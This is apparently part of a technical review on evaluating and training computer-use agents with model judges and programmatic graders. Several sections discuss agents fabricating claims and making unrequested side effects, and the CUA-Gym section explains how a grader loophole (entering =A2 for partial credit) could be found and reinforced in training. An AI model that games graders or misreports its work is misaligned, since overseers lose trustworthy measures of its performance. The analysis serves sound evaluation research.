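1. A model writes a rubric from the instruction alone.
2. The model rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each.
3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and drops criteria that turned out not to apply, such as "buy non-organic blueberries if there are no organic ones".
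4. It scores the rubric once from the agent's text and actions, and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the agent made up.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody requested.
6. It returns a process score, a yes or no on the outcome, and a diagnosis of any failure.

The model has to write the rubric before it reads the attempt. In an early version, the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single request, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Some rubrics also added requirements that the user hadn't asked for. When the user asked for a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify, an early rubric also required ticket information and links.

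The criteria must also be independent, so that one early mistake doesn't lower the process score several times. One task asks for the net worth of the member of Nsync or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not on the next criterion, looking up the chosen person's net worth. The outcome can still be a failure.

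Checking evidence for each criterion can catch small errors, such as an agent's report that an image-captioning model improved on earlier work by 6.2% when the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%. But this checking takes a lot of computation, about 65 model calls for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

### AgentRewardBench: strict graders and generous judges

In 2025, Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench, the first large comparison of judges with web benchmarks' own graders. They had six experts label 1,302 attempts by four agents on five benchmarks, then measured the precision and recall of 12 judges. Precision is the share of the attempts a judge passed that the experts also labeled successful. Recall is the share of the attempts the experts labeled successful that the judge passed.

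The most precise judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own graders had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the successes.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of passes for each true success. The result is 0.67 for the graders and 1.19 for GPT-4o, so the graders under-reported success by a third and the judge over-reported it by about a fifth. The errors were not equal across agents, as the success rates on WebArena show:

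| Agent | Experts | WebArena's grader | GPT-4o judge | WebJudge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 30.3% | 14.5% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL. WebArena's grader rejected too many runs and the GPT-4o judge accepted too many, so both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

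Xue and colleagues supplied the two WebJudge columns. Using o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision across AgentRewardBench, exceeding the earlier 70% ceiling. But this version also rejected many successes, and its WebArena scores are closer to the official grader's than to the experts'. A strict judge can therefore under-report success, much as a strict program can.

The result applies to the graders of that period, many of which matched text or page addresses. It is weaker evidence about graders that read a database. The experts may also have been too generous in labeling attempts as successes. The expert who disputed 8 of 30 of their success labels thought they were. If so, the graders rejected fewer real successes than the recall figure suggests.

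### The Universal Verifier against human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of human-labelled attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, which came from Online-Mind2Web. The table gives the error rates for outcome verdicts, with Microsoft's set first and Browserbase's second.

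| Judge | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

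The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers who each pass a random 16% of attempts agree on about 73% of them, since 0.16² + 0.84² ≈ 0.73. If two reviewers with the same pass rate agree on 88% of attempts, κ is about 0.55.

The verifier has a false positive rate of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager's judge. Part of that difference comes from the model, because the older judges' rates on Microsoft's set fell to 7% and 10% when they also ran on GPT-5.2. Their rates on the Browserbase set remained above 25%, so the verifier's design also seems to help. The Browserbase set is the fairer test, because a Microsoft researcher had refined the verifier over 32 experiments using Microsoft's set.

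The published rates imply that Fara-7B succeeded on about 17 of the Browserbase tasks and failed about 89. The verifier would have passed about 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong even though its false positive rate was 8%. Someone who wants to collect only successful attempts needs to know the share of passes that are wrong rather than the false positive rate.

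The verifier also rejected almost a third of the successes in both sets, though this share probably varies between agents. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the verifier gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 71.0%, while the benchmark's own judge gave it 90.6%. If the verifier rejected 31% of successes, even a perfect agent would score only 69%, so the verifier probably accepted a larger share of this agent's successes than of Fara-7B's.

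Rosset and colleagues also conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They compare its κ of 0.58 on the Browserbase set with 0.53 to 0.57 between the annotators. But the annotators judged each attempt twice, first without the verifier's output and then after seeing its verdict and reasons. Before they saw the output, the verifier's κ with the annotators was only 0.39, while the annotators' κ with each other was 0.57. The verifier's κ rose to 0.63 after the annotators saw its output and changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments.

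Some changes clearly corrected human mistakes. In a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, one annotator had trusted the agent's filters and overlooked a cheaper listing on the same page. Other annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. Showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts would have helped to distinguish real corrections from deference.

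### Competent attempts at the wrong task

A judge can easily recognise an attempt that obviously breaks down as a failure. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges on attempts that look successful but carry out a slightly different request. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the recordings gives two competent attempts at the wrong task. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing, colouring and exporting a logo with a pentagon.

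The benchmark has 523 matching items and 850 mismatched ones, with a median length of 121 steps. The researchers had three open models judge each item eight times, and the hard subset consists of the 528 items on which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts matched the label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of mismatches rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

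| Judge | How it receives the attempt | Successes accepted | Mismatches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opens files and screenshots with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Opens files and screenshots with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Opens files and screenshots with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
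| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge on the hard subset, and it scored 92.6% on the easier one. Tools improved GPT-5.5's result but worsened Qwen's. Qwen scored 71.6% in one harness but 51.2% in another, which is little better than always giving the same answer. A judge's accuracy figure therefore applies to the model and its harness together.

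The researchers chose these items for being difficult, so the 80.9% does not estimate accuracy on ordinary attempts. Some mislabeled items may also have ended up in the hard subset, because judges that assess them correctly disagree with their labels. The researchers did not measure agreement between independent annotators, so it is difficult to know how many of the subset's labels are wrong.

The judges were weakest on side effects. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 77.7% of the attempts that missed their main goal but only 24.1% of those that met the goal and also did something harmful. To be counted as correct, a judge had to choose the right category as well as fail the attempt, so the measure exaggerates how many side effects were missed. Some were still missed, as when Claude Opus 4.7 passed an attempt that posted a project update to an all-staff channel, which the user had not asked for.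 Judges also report side effects that did not occur. In AgentRewardBench, only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's warnings about side effects were correct. A database comparison is much better suited to finding extra changes, provided that the grader's author includes the relevant records.

### The same attempts judged by code, a model and people

Wei and colleagues compared the two methods by having human annotators, a model judge and their own hard-coded checks evaluate completed attempts at 120 OpenComputer tasks. The judge and the hard-coded checks used the same checklist. For each item, the judge first picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

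| | Agreement with people on tasks | Agreement on checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded checks | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 97.3% |
| Model judge | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 92.2% |

A 5-point gap on single items became a 15-point gap on whole tasks. Many of the judge's errors involved details too small to see easily on the screen. For example, an agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the file finds one cell filled and the other empty. Terminal work is also hard to judge from screenshots because earlier output scrolls out of view.

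The comparison favours code in two ways. Wei and colleagues had removed 17 generated tasks that code could not fully check, such as drawing an arrow between two particular boxes in a diagram. Both methods also used the same checklist, so the comparison does not test how well either handles a valid solution that the checklist excludes. For tasks whose success depends on stored values, though, the result is good evidence that code is more accurate.

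The checks reached this level only after repair. Earlier versions agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only 6 percentage points more often than the judge. In a test of the repair procedure on 450 simple tasks, the checks and a language model disagreed on 159. The checks were wrong in 76 of these cases, and the procedure fixed 68 of them. A judge can therefore help debug a grader even if it is less accurate than the finished version.

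### Judging one subgoal at a time

Judges do better when each question is small and explicit. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal therefore gets more credit than one that fails at the first, even if neither produces the final file. For each step, a judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

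The researchers compared the judge's answers with 67,264 human labels. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives yes and no answers equal weight and reaches 100 when every answer is right.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal did the agent target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
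| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge came close to the human annotators on completion but did badly on feasibility. It labeled 5.1% of the cases infeasible, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. One difficulty is that a menu option that seems to be missing might be inside a submenu the agent never opened.

Across whole attempts, the judge correctly determined whether a subgoal had been completed 94.1% of the time. Tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, so if errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks. People, who were right about 95.6% of subgoals, would do so in 66% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make both task-level figures higher.

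### Different scores for identical files

Shi and colleagues gave Scale AI's production judge three byte-identical copies of one output. The judge scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. A language model normally generates text partly at random, so the same input can produce different reasoning and a different verdict.

Averages over many tasks vary less than individual verdicts. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same attempts, the standard deviation of an agent's success rate was 1.1 percentage points on average and never above 1.8. Many individual verdicts could still have changed between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Random variation also makes it harder to tell whether a change has improved a judge. The Universal Verifier's κ on outcomes ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts.

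Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote removes some of the randomness. If a judge is right with probability 0.8 each time, independently, a majority of three is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

But voting triples the cost and doesn't help when every run lacks the same evidence. In another Scale AI test, a judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct, though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". With a vision model to read the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98. The new set-up also caught a chart in which another model had drawn a loss as a gain.

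In the first set-up, the judge therefore scored a correct memo too low and gave credit for charts it had never received. A third verdict, such as "not enough evidence", would prevent the second error if the judge used it reliably.

### What judges can do that graders cannot

A model judge is often the only automatic way to grade tasks on a live website. Researchers can write checks for particular page addresses or buttons, but these soon go out of date. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset, 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions. A judge can still compare the agent's screenshots with the instruction after a site's layout changes, but people have to replace tasks that have become impossible.

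Judges are also useful for assessing visual quality. A program can confirm that a slide contains a title, three boxes and an arrow, but it's much harder to write one that can tell whether the arrow joins the right boxes or whether the text is readable. Dong and colleagues note that Agents' Last Exam uses both programs and judges to compare the agent's files with hidden reference answers.

A judge can also accept a valid solution that nobody foresaw. If the user asks the agent to book a table through one website and it makes the same booking through another, a grader that reads the first site's records will mark the task as failed. The Universal Verifier's instructions treat the booking as the main intent and the website as flexible unless the user insisted on it. This avoids some false negatives, but the judge has to infer what the user cares about and could be wrong, for example if the user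 has loyalty points on the first website.

A model judge needs no task-specific code, whereas each OSWorld grader took about two hours to write. But the cost of a grader is mostly in writing it once, while a judge adds a charge for every attempt. Judging one AgentHorizon attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40. At that price, judging the 10,140 attempts per model in Thinkingbox-Bench would cost about $4,100. A judge is therefore cheaper when there are many tasks with only a few attempts at each, but a grader is cheaper for thousands of attempts at the same tasks, as in training.

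### Combining judges with programs

One way to combine the methods is to give the judge better evidence. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extends WebJudge to desktop tasks. The extended version, CUAJudge, also compares the initial and final states of the environment, and it must cite a screenshot or action for its decision on each key point. It agreed with people on 93.7% of 288 attempts. On 1,444 OSWorld attempts, it agreed with the benchmark's graders 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for WebJudge.

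The OSWorld result shows that a judge can agree with the graders at a high rate and still identify successes poorly. On attempts by OpenAI's o3 model, CUAJudge agreed with the graders 89.4% of the time, its highest rate for any of the four agents. But the graders had failed 58% of the o3 attempts that CUAJudge passed, and CUAJudge rejected half of the attempts that the graders passed. These figures imply that o3 succeeded on about 9% of tasks by the graders' count, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the graders about 91% of the time.

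The judge in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) can inspect the computer after the agent has stopped. It can retrieve saved screenshots and files, run read-only shell commands, and open programs or web pages. Suppose the agent had to export a report on overdue invoices as a PDF. The record shows that the agent clicked "Export", but the export could still have failed. A file check shows that the PDF exists, but its contents could still be wrong, so the judge can open it and compare them with the original workbook.

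A judge that clicks around in the agent's workspace could also change the result it is assessing. NorthCUA's harness therefore saves evidence of the end state before the judge inspects it and records the judge's actions separately. During reinforcement learning, the team uses task-specific programs rather than this judge to supply the scores. The judge helps select recorded attempts as training examples and checks requirements for which no program exists.

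Scale AI starts with a rubric written by professionals. Shi and colleagues convert every item that code can check accurately into a program. A model judges the rest, after a human expert has verified that the model receives the inputs it needs. For a financial memo, code could check the totals and the model could judge the explanation.

Shi and colleagues report that the converted checks agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed, so the checks rarely reject what the judge accepts. This result is not evidence that the checks catch errors, because a check that passed everything would agree on 100% of those items. To test whether each converted check catches errors, Scale AI now runs it on a defective document before using it.

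### How far to trust the human labels

All these comparisons treat human labels as the right answer, although people make mistakes too. If each of two annotators is wrong with probability e, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For AgentRewardBench's agreement rate of 89.3%, this means:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.893

This gives e ≈ 0.057. Even a perfect judge would agree with one annotator only 94.3% of the time, so small differences between judges near that level mean little.

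The calculation probably underestimates the errors, because people tend to overlook the same things. Two annotators who trust a plausible final page will agree and both be wrong. When Browserbase's annotators changed their outcome judgments after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasons, 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Annotators who work from screenshots also miss any state that the screen does not show.

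People find it difficult to confirm even their own successes. The AgentHorizon annotators made 850 recordings, each intended to satisfy an instruction they had written. After review, the researchers excluded 327 from the successes because they could not resolve doubts about them. More effort helps. The OSWorld-Pro annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and a reviewer labelled every attempt independently before comparing labels. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for identifying the subgoal.

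### Matching the method to the task

Which method is better depends mainly on where the evidence is and how precisely someone can state the requirement in advance.

| Task | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer money, edit a record or change a setting in software that the evaluator controls | Program that reads the state | The rule omits a requirement or rejects a valid result |
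| Enter exact values in a spreadsheet or document | Program that reads the file | The program rejects a harmless difference in format |
| Find or book something on a live website | Judge with screenshots and actions, plus human review of a sample | The page does not show whether the request took effect |
| Design a slide or write a tactful email | Judge that receives the finished work in full | The verdict varies, and reasonable people disagree |
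| Prepare a financial report with charts and an explanation | Program for the figures, judge for the rest | A wrong figure costs too little in the combined score |
| Complete a task without unwanted changes | Comparison of the state before and after, with a judge for ambiguous changes | The comparison leaves out the affected records |

An evaluator who can run both a model judge and an oracle grader should have people review the attempts where the two disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

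## Training experiments in which the grader supplies the reward

Developers use graders in two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the grader rewards the model's attempts, and the model learns from those rewards. In supervised training, the model imitates recorded attempts, which the grader filters for quality.

### The training loop

One round of reinforcement learning on computer tasks usually runs as follows:

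1. The training system picks a batch of tasks and starts several copies of the environment for each, all reset to the task's starting state.
2. The current model attempts the task in every copy. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The grader inspects each end state and returns a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The system compares the attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group.
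5. The system adjusts the model so that actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.
6. It resets the copies and repeats the process with the updated model.

Comparing attempts within a group adjusts for difficulty, because a pass counts for more on a task the model usually fails. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), instead trains a second model to predict the expected reward. In the simplest version of the group method, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so unnecessary actions in a successful attempt also become more likely.

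### Eight attempts at the $40 transfer

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to send $40 to Dana Ruiz and three succeed. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈)/8

so each success gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. Now change a single verdict. In the false positive, one of the failed attempts paid Dana Reyes and the grader checked only the amount. In the false negative, the grader rejected a correct payment because of the note "lunch".

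| | All verdicts correct | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of the other successes | +0.625 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Advantage of the other failures | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of the misgraded attempt | none misgraded | +0.5 instead of −0.375 | −0.25 instead of +0.625 |

The false positive makes training encourage paying Dana Reyes just as strongly as paying Dana Ruiz. It also changes the advantages of the seven correctly graded attempts, because every attempt's advantage is calculated from the same average reward.

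One wrong verdict has the most influence when the other attempts all have the same result. If all eight attempts fail and the grader is right about each, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the grader passes one of them by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and the others get −0.125, so training reinforces only a failed attempt. False positives are therefore most harmful on tasks the model can't yet do. On tasks it always completes, one false negative gives a correct attempt an advantage of −0.875.

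Random grading errors partly average out over many groups. If the grader accepts a share s of successes and a share f of failures, a success receives an average reward of s and a failure receives f. Training still favours success if s is larger than f, but more weakly. A grader that never checks the recipient makes the same mistake every time, and the model can learn to rely on it. Two graders with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects in training.

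### What a training backend contains

The training backend is everything needed to run this loop at scale:

- a pool of environment copies, with software that assigns, resets and repairs them
- servers that run the current model, and the harness that connects it to the environments
- the graders, with rules for attempts that crash or time out
- code that turns long trajectories into training examples
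- the trainer, which computes advantages and updates the model
- regular tests on held-out tasks, which developers can use to choose the version they report

Two projects trained models in very different settings. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used automatically generated tasks in *CUA-GYM*, while Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used a smaller set of purpose-built applications in *Echoverse*.

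| Setting | CUA-Gym | Echoverse |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group | 16 | 8 |
| Tasks per update | 128 | 16 |
| Updates | 1,000 in a full run | 50 at the reported version |
| Step limit in training | 100 | 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | None | Small |
| Reward | Score from 0 to 1 from a program | Verdict on the final database or answer, plus a model judge's verdict on each step |

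A larger group makes the model more likely to learn something from a hard task. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the model learns nothing from that group. With 16 attempts, the probability is 44%. To reduce the number of such groups, Pandya and colleagues sampled the starting model four times on each task and kept only the tasks it solved one to three times.

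The step limit can change how an agent works. During CUA-Gym's training, the model began issuing several actions per turn without waiting for a new screenshot, which shortened its attempts by 33% to 45%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit, because attempts that finish in time earn more reward than those that run out of steps. Most of the combined actions were harmless pairs, such as typing text and pressing a key.

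If the virtual machine freezes and the attempt gets a reward of 0, training discourages actions that may have been correct. CUA-Gym's backend starts up to 20 attempts per task, discards the invalid ones and keeps the first 16 valid ones. If "first" means first to finish, this rule favours short attempts.

The method described in the main text of the CUA-Gym paper divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation and penalizes drift from a reference model. According to the appendix, the reported runs did neither. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise the +0.875 in the all-failures example to about +2.6, so a reader who followed the main text would give much more weight to a lone false positive.

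### CUA-Gym: graders written without seeing the solution

CUA-Gym has 32,112 tasks according to the paper, or 32,122 according to the project's web page, *CUA-Gym*. Each task has a starting state and a grader. The tasks cover 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitations of web applications such as email, project management and online shops.

AI agents wrote both the tasks and the graders. For each task, one agent, the Generator, wrote two scripts, one to create the starting state and one to create a correct end state. A second agent, the Discriminator, wrote the grader without access to the Generator's scripts or working folder. Wang and colleagues imposed this restriction because an agent that writes both the scripts and the grader tends to produce a grader that retraces how the solution was built instead of checking whether the task is done.

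The pipeline accepts a task only if five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state runs without an error.
2. The script for the correct end state does too.
3. The grader gives the correct end state a score of 1.
4. It gives the untouched starting state a score of 0.
5. The grader's code contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as giving credit just because a file exists.

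If a condition fails, the agents revise their work for up to five rounds. The barrier hides the solution script from the Discriminator, but the Discriminator can still read the correct end state that the script produces. Both agents read the same instruction and notes on the application, so they can misunderstand a request in the same way.

The third and fourth conditions test the grader on only two states, so a grader can meet both and still give credit for wrong work, as in the stress test by Shi and colleagues. One example grader in the CUA-Gym paper can also give credit in this way. The task asks for a spreadsheet formula that pads employee numbers to five digits with the TEXT function. The grader gives 0.7 points for TEXT formulas with the right format and 0.3 for references to the correct cells, but any formula that mentions the cell earns the 0.3, even if it doesn't use TEXT. An agent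 that entered =A2, =A3 and so on down the column would score 0.3 without padding any numbers. In a group where every other attempt scored 0, training would reinforce that behaviour. The grader would also reject the valid formula =TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5)), because it searches for the literal text "00000".

Two later filters catch some faults. A panel of language models reviews each task, and about 3,100 tasks failed this review. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempts the rest, and both the grader and a vision-language judge score its attempts. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks that were trivial for the model or that it could not solve. If the two scores differ too much, the task goes back for repair. Comparing the scores helps catch the spreadsheet problem only if the strong model happens to make the mistake.

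Training gives a model many chances to find the remaining loopholes. Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks for reinforcement learning. At 128 tasks per update, a run of 1,000 updates uses each task about 12 times, with 16 attempts each time, for a total of roughly 190 attempts per task. If the model had a 1% chance of stumbling on a task's loophole in each attempt, it would have about an 85% chance of finding it at least once.

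### What CUA-Gym's models gained

Wang and colleagues trained two open models from the Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | After | WebArena before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of their improvement could have come from copying a stronger model. The smaller model's gain, however, appears to have come during reinforcement learning, because it scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after the imitation stage, slightly less than before. Imitation may still have prepared it for reinforcement learning.

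The OSWorld gains, around 28 and 38 tasks, are large enough to take seriously. The WebArena gains are weaker evidence. Even if the researchers ran all 812 tasks, the sampling error would be nearly ±5 points for a comparison of two independent runs, and somewhat less when both models face the same tasks. The largest training runs also used a single random seed, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

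Some of the larger gain on OSWorld could come from familiarity with the same programs or with what this style of grader accepts. The training tasks include desktop programs that OSWorld also tests, such as the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, and they use OSWorld's format for graders. WebArena's sites do not appear in the training set, so the smaller gains there may reflect how well the training transfers.

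More data helped. The smaller model reached a higher score with about 12,000 training tasks than with 3,000 or 1,400. Wang and colleagues also claim that a wider range of environments brings gains that more trajectories can't replace. They tested this with supervised training on Claude's successful attempts:

| Environments | Attempts per environment | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
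| 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 with the same amount of data improved performance modestly, and then doubling the data improved it much more. The researchers would also have needed to train a model on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments to support the claim.

Wang and colleagues link to public pages for the dataset, code and web environments, and promise to release the generation pipeline and trained models. The public applications have generic names and neutral colours instead of the originals' branding. The researchers plan to review the imitations of financial, health and government services further, and may replace some with generic substitutes. The public set may therefore differ from the one they trained on.

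### Echoverse: deep and shallow environments

Pandya and colleagues argue that the quality of each environment matters more than the number of environments. They call an environment deep if an agent can complete every intended workflow and each workflow leaves a checkable effect in the database. A booking site is shallow if it has many pages but no working control for the number of guests.

Echoverse has ten such applications, including a bank, an email program and a lodging site, and two collections of date pickers and search filters. Its grader records how the database changed during the attempt. A language model compares these changes, or the agent's answer to a question, with a reference taken from the database. The model doesn't receive screenshots or the agent's description of what it did. It is instructed to ignore extra changes. An agent that sent the $40 and also changed the customer's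 address would get the full outcome reward, so training would do little to discourage the second change.

To test the effect of depth, the researchers built shallow and deep imitations of two live websites. They used supervised learning to train one model on successful attempts from the shallow pair and another on attempts from the deep pair, then tested both on the real sites.

| Live website | Base model | Trained on shallow environments | Trained on deep environments |
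|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that training in a shallow environment can be worse than no training. The evidence is thin. There were only a few dozen tasks per site, so a change of 5 points on Allrecipes is about two tasks. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is about six of 37 tasks, and the sampling error on such a difference is around 22 points for independent runs. The benchmark's standard model judge scored the attempts, and graders of this type have a record of being generous. The two sets of training data were similar in size but not matched, and the shallow environments had shorter, simpler tasks. The models trained in the deeper environments may have learned more from longer tasks rather than from better software.

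A larger supervised experiment trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 across all twelve environments. The model's average score in tests within these environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. It improved less on live websites, where many tasks are of a different kind. With a browser service that avoids most blocks, its score rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

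### Repairing an environment before training on it

When an agent fails in a generated environment, the cause may be a fault in the software or the grader. The Echoverse team has AI agents investigate failed attempts and repair any faults before using the results for training. Such faults can badly distort an agent's results. In the forum application, fixes to the interface and loading speed raised the number of tasks solved in one set of 37 from 0 to 36. In the chat application, the grader no longer matched the data, and realigning it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

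In the lodging application, EchoStay, a broken guest-count control blocked many bookings. A model trained on data from the first version scored 16.2%, and a model trained on data from the repaired version scored 38.5%. But each model was tested in the version that supplied its training data. The second test had working controls, new tasks and updated reference answers, so a model of unchanged ability might also have scored higher on it.

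In the paper's main results, the base model scored 20.5% on EchoStay without the full training, more than the 16.2% scored by the model trained and tested on the first version. If the main results use the repaired version, as the matching scores for GPT-5.4 suggest, the gain over the base model is about 18 points rather than 22.

Pandya and colleagues reply that the environment, tasks and grader can't be separated, because a broken booking page makes some tasks impossible. This is a fair reason for not testing each repair alone. But they could have tested both trained models on the repaired version, which would have shown how much the better training data helped.

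### Reinforcement learning in Echoverse

The reinforcement learning experiment started from the model trained on GPT-5.4's attempts and used 353 tasks from five applications. On 125 held-out tasks, 25 from each application, the score rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of 11 or 12 tasks. Sampling error would be about 12 points for independent runs, though testing both versions on the same tasks reduces it. The result is encouraging, but the experiment should be repeated with more tasks and several seeds.

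The held-out tasks came from the same five applications, so the score measures progress on new requests in familiar software. The oracle grader supplied only part of the reward. It is hard to tell from a final verdict which of fifty steps helped, so a vision-language model scored each step 1 if it had a useful effect and 0 if it was a repeat, an error or a dead end. To keep the agent from being rewarded for plausible steps alone, the last step received no reward from this model when the final outcome was wrong.

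The researchers excluded the step judge from the held-out scores, so its errors can't inflate the 68.0% directly. But they didn't do a training run with the final verdict alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the database check and how much from the judge.

### Correcting the reward from a noisy judge

When no program can check the result, a judge has to supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) use a small vision-language model as the judge and give it only the instruction and the last screenshot. They treat its verdict as a noisy yes or no and correct for its average errors.

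Let r̃ be the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let e₊ and e₋ be its false negative and false positive rates. The corrected reward r̂ applies the earlier formula for estimating a true success rate from a measured one to a single verdict:

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

If the judge rejects 20% of true successes and passes 10% of true failures, the denominator is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A pass verdict then gives a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a fail verdict gives −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, for a true success and 0 for a true failure.

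Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the error rates for each operating system on labelled attempts at separate tasks. They then trained the agent UI-TARS with PPO and tested it on three benchmarks with their usual graders:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected rewards, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
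| Raw verdicts, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

When each operating system had its own model, training on the corrected reward produced scores averaging 5.1 points higher than training on the raw verdict. With a single model for all systems, the advantage was only 1.6 points. On OSWorld it was 1.4 points in both cases, or about five tasks, and the paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

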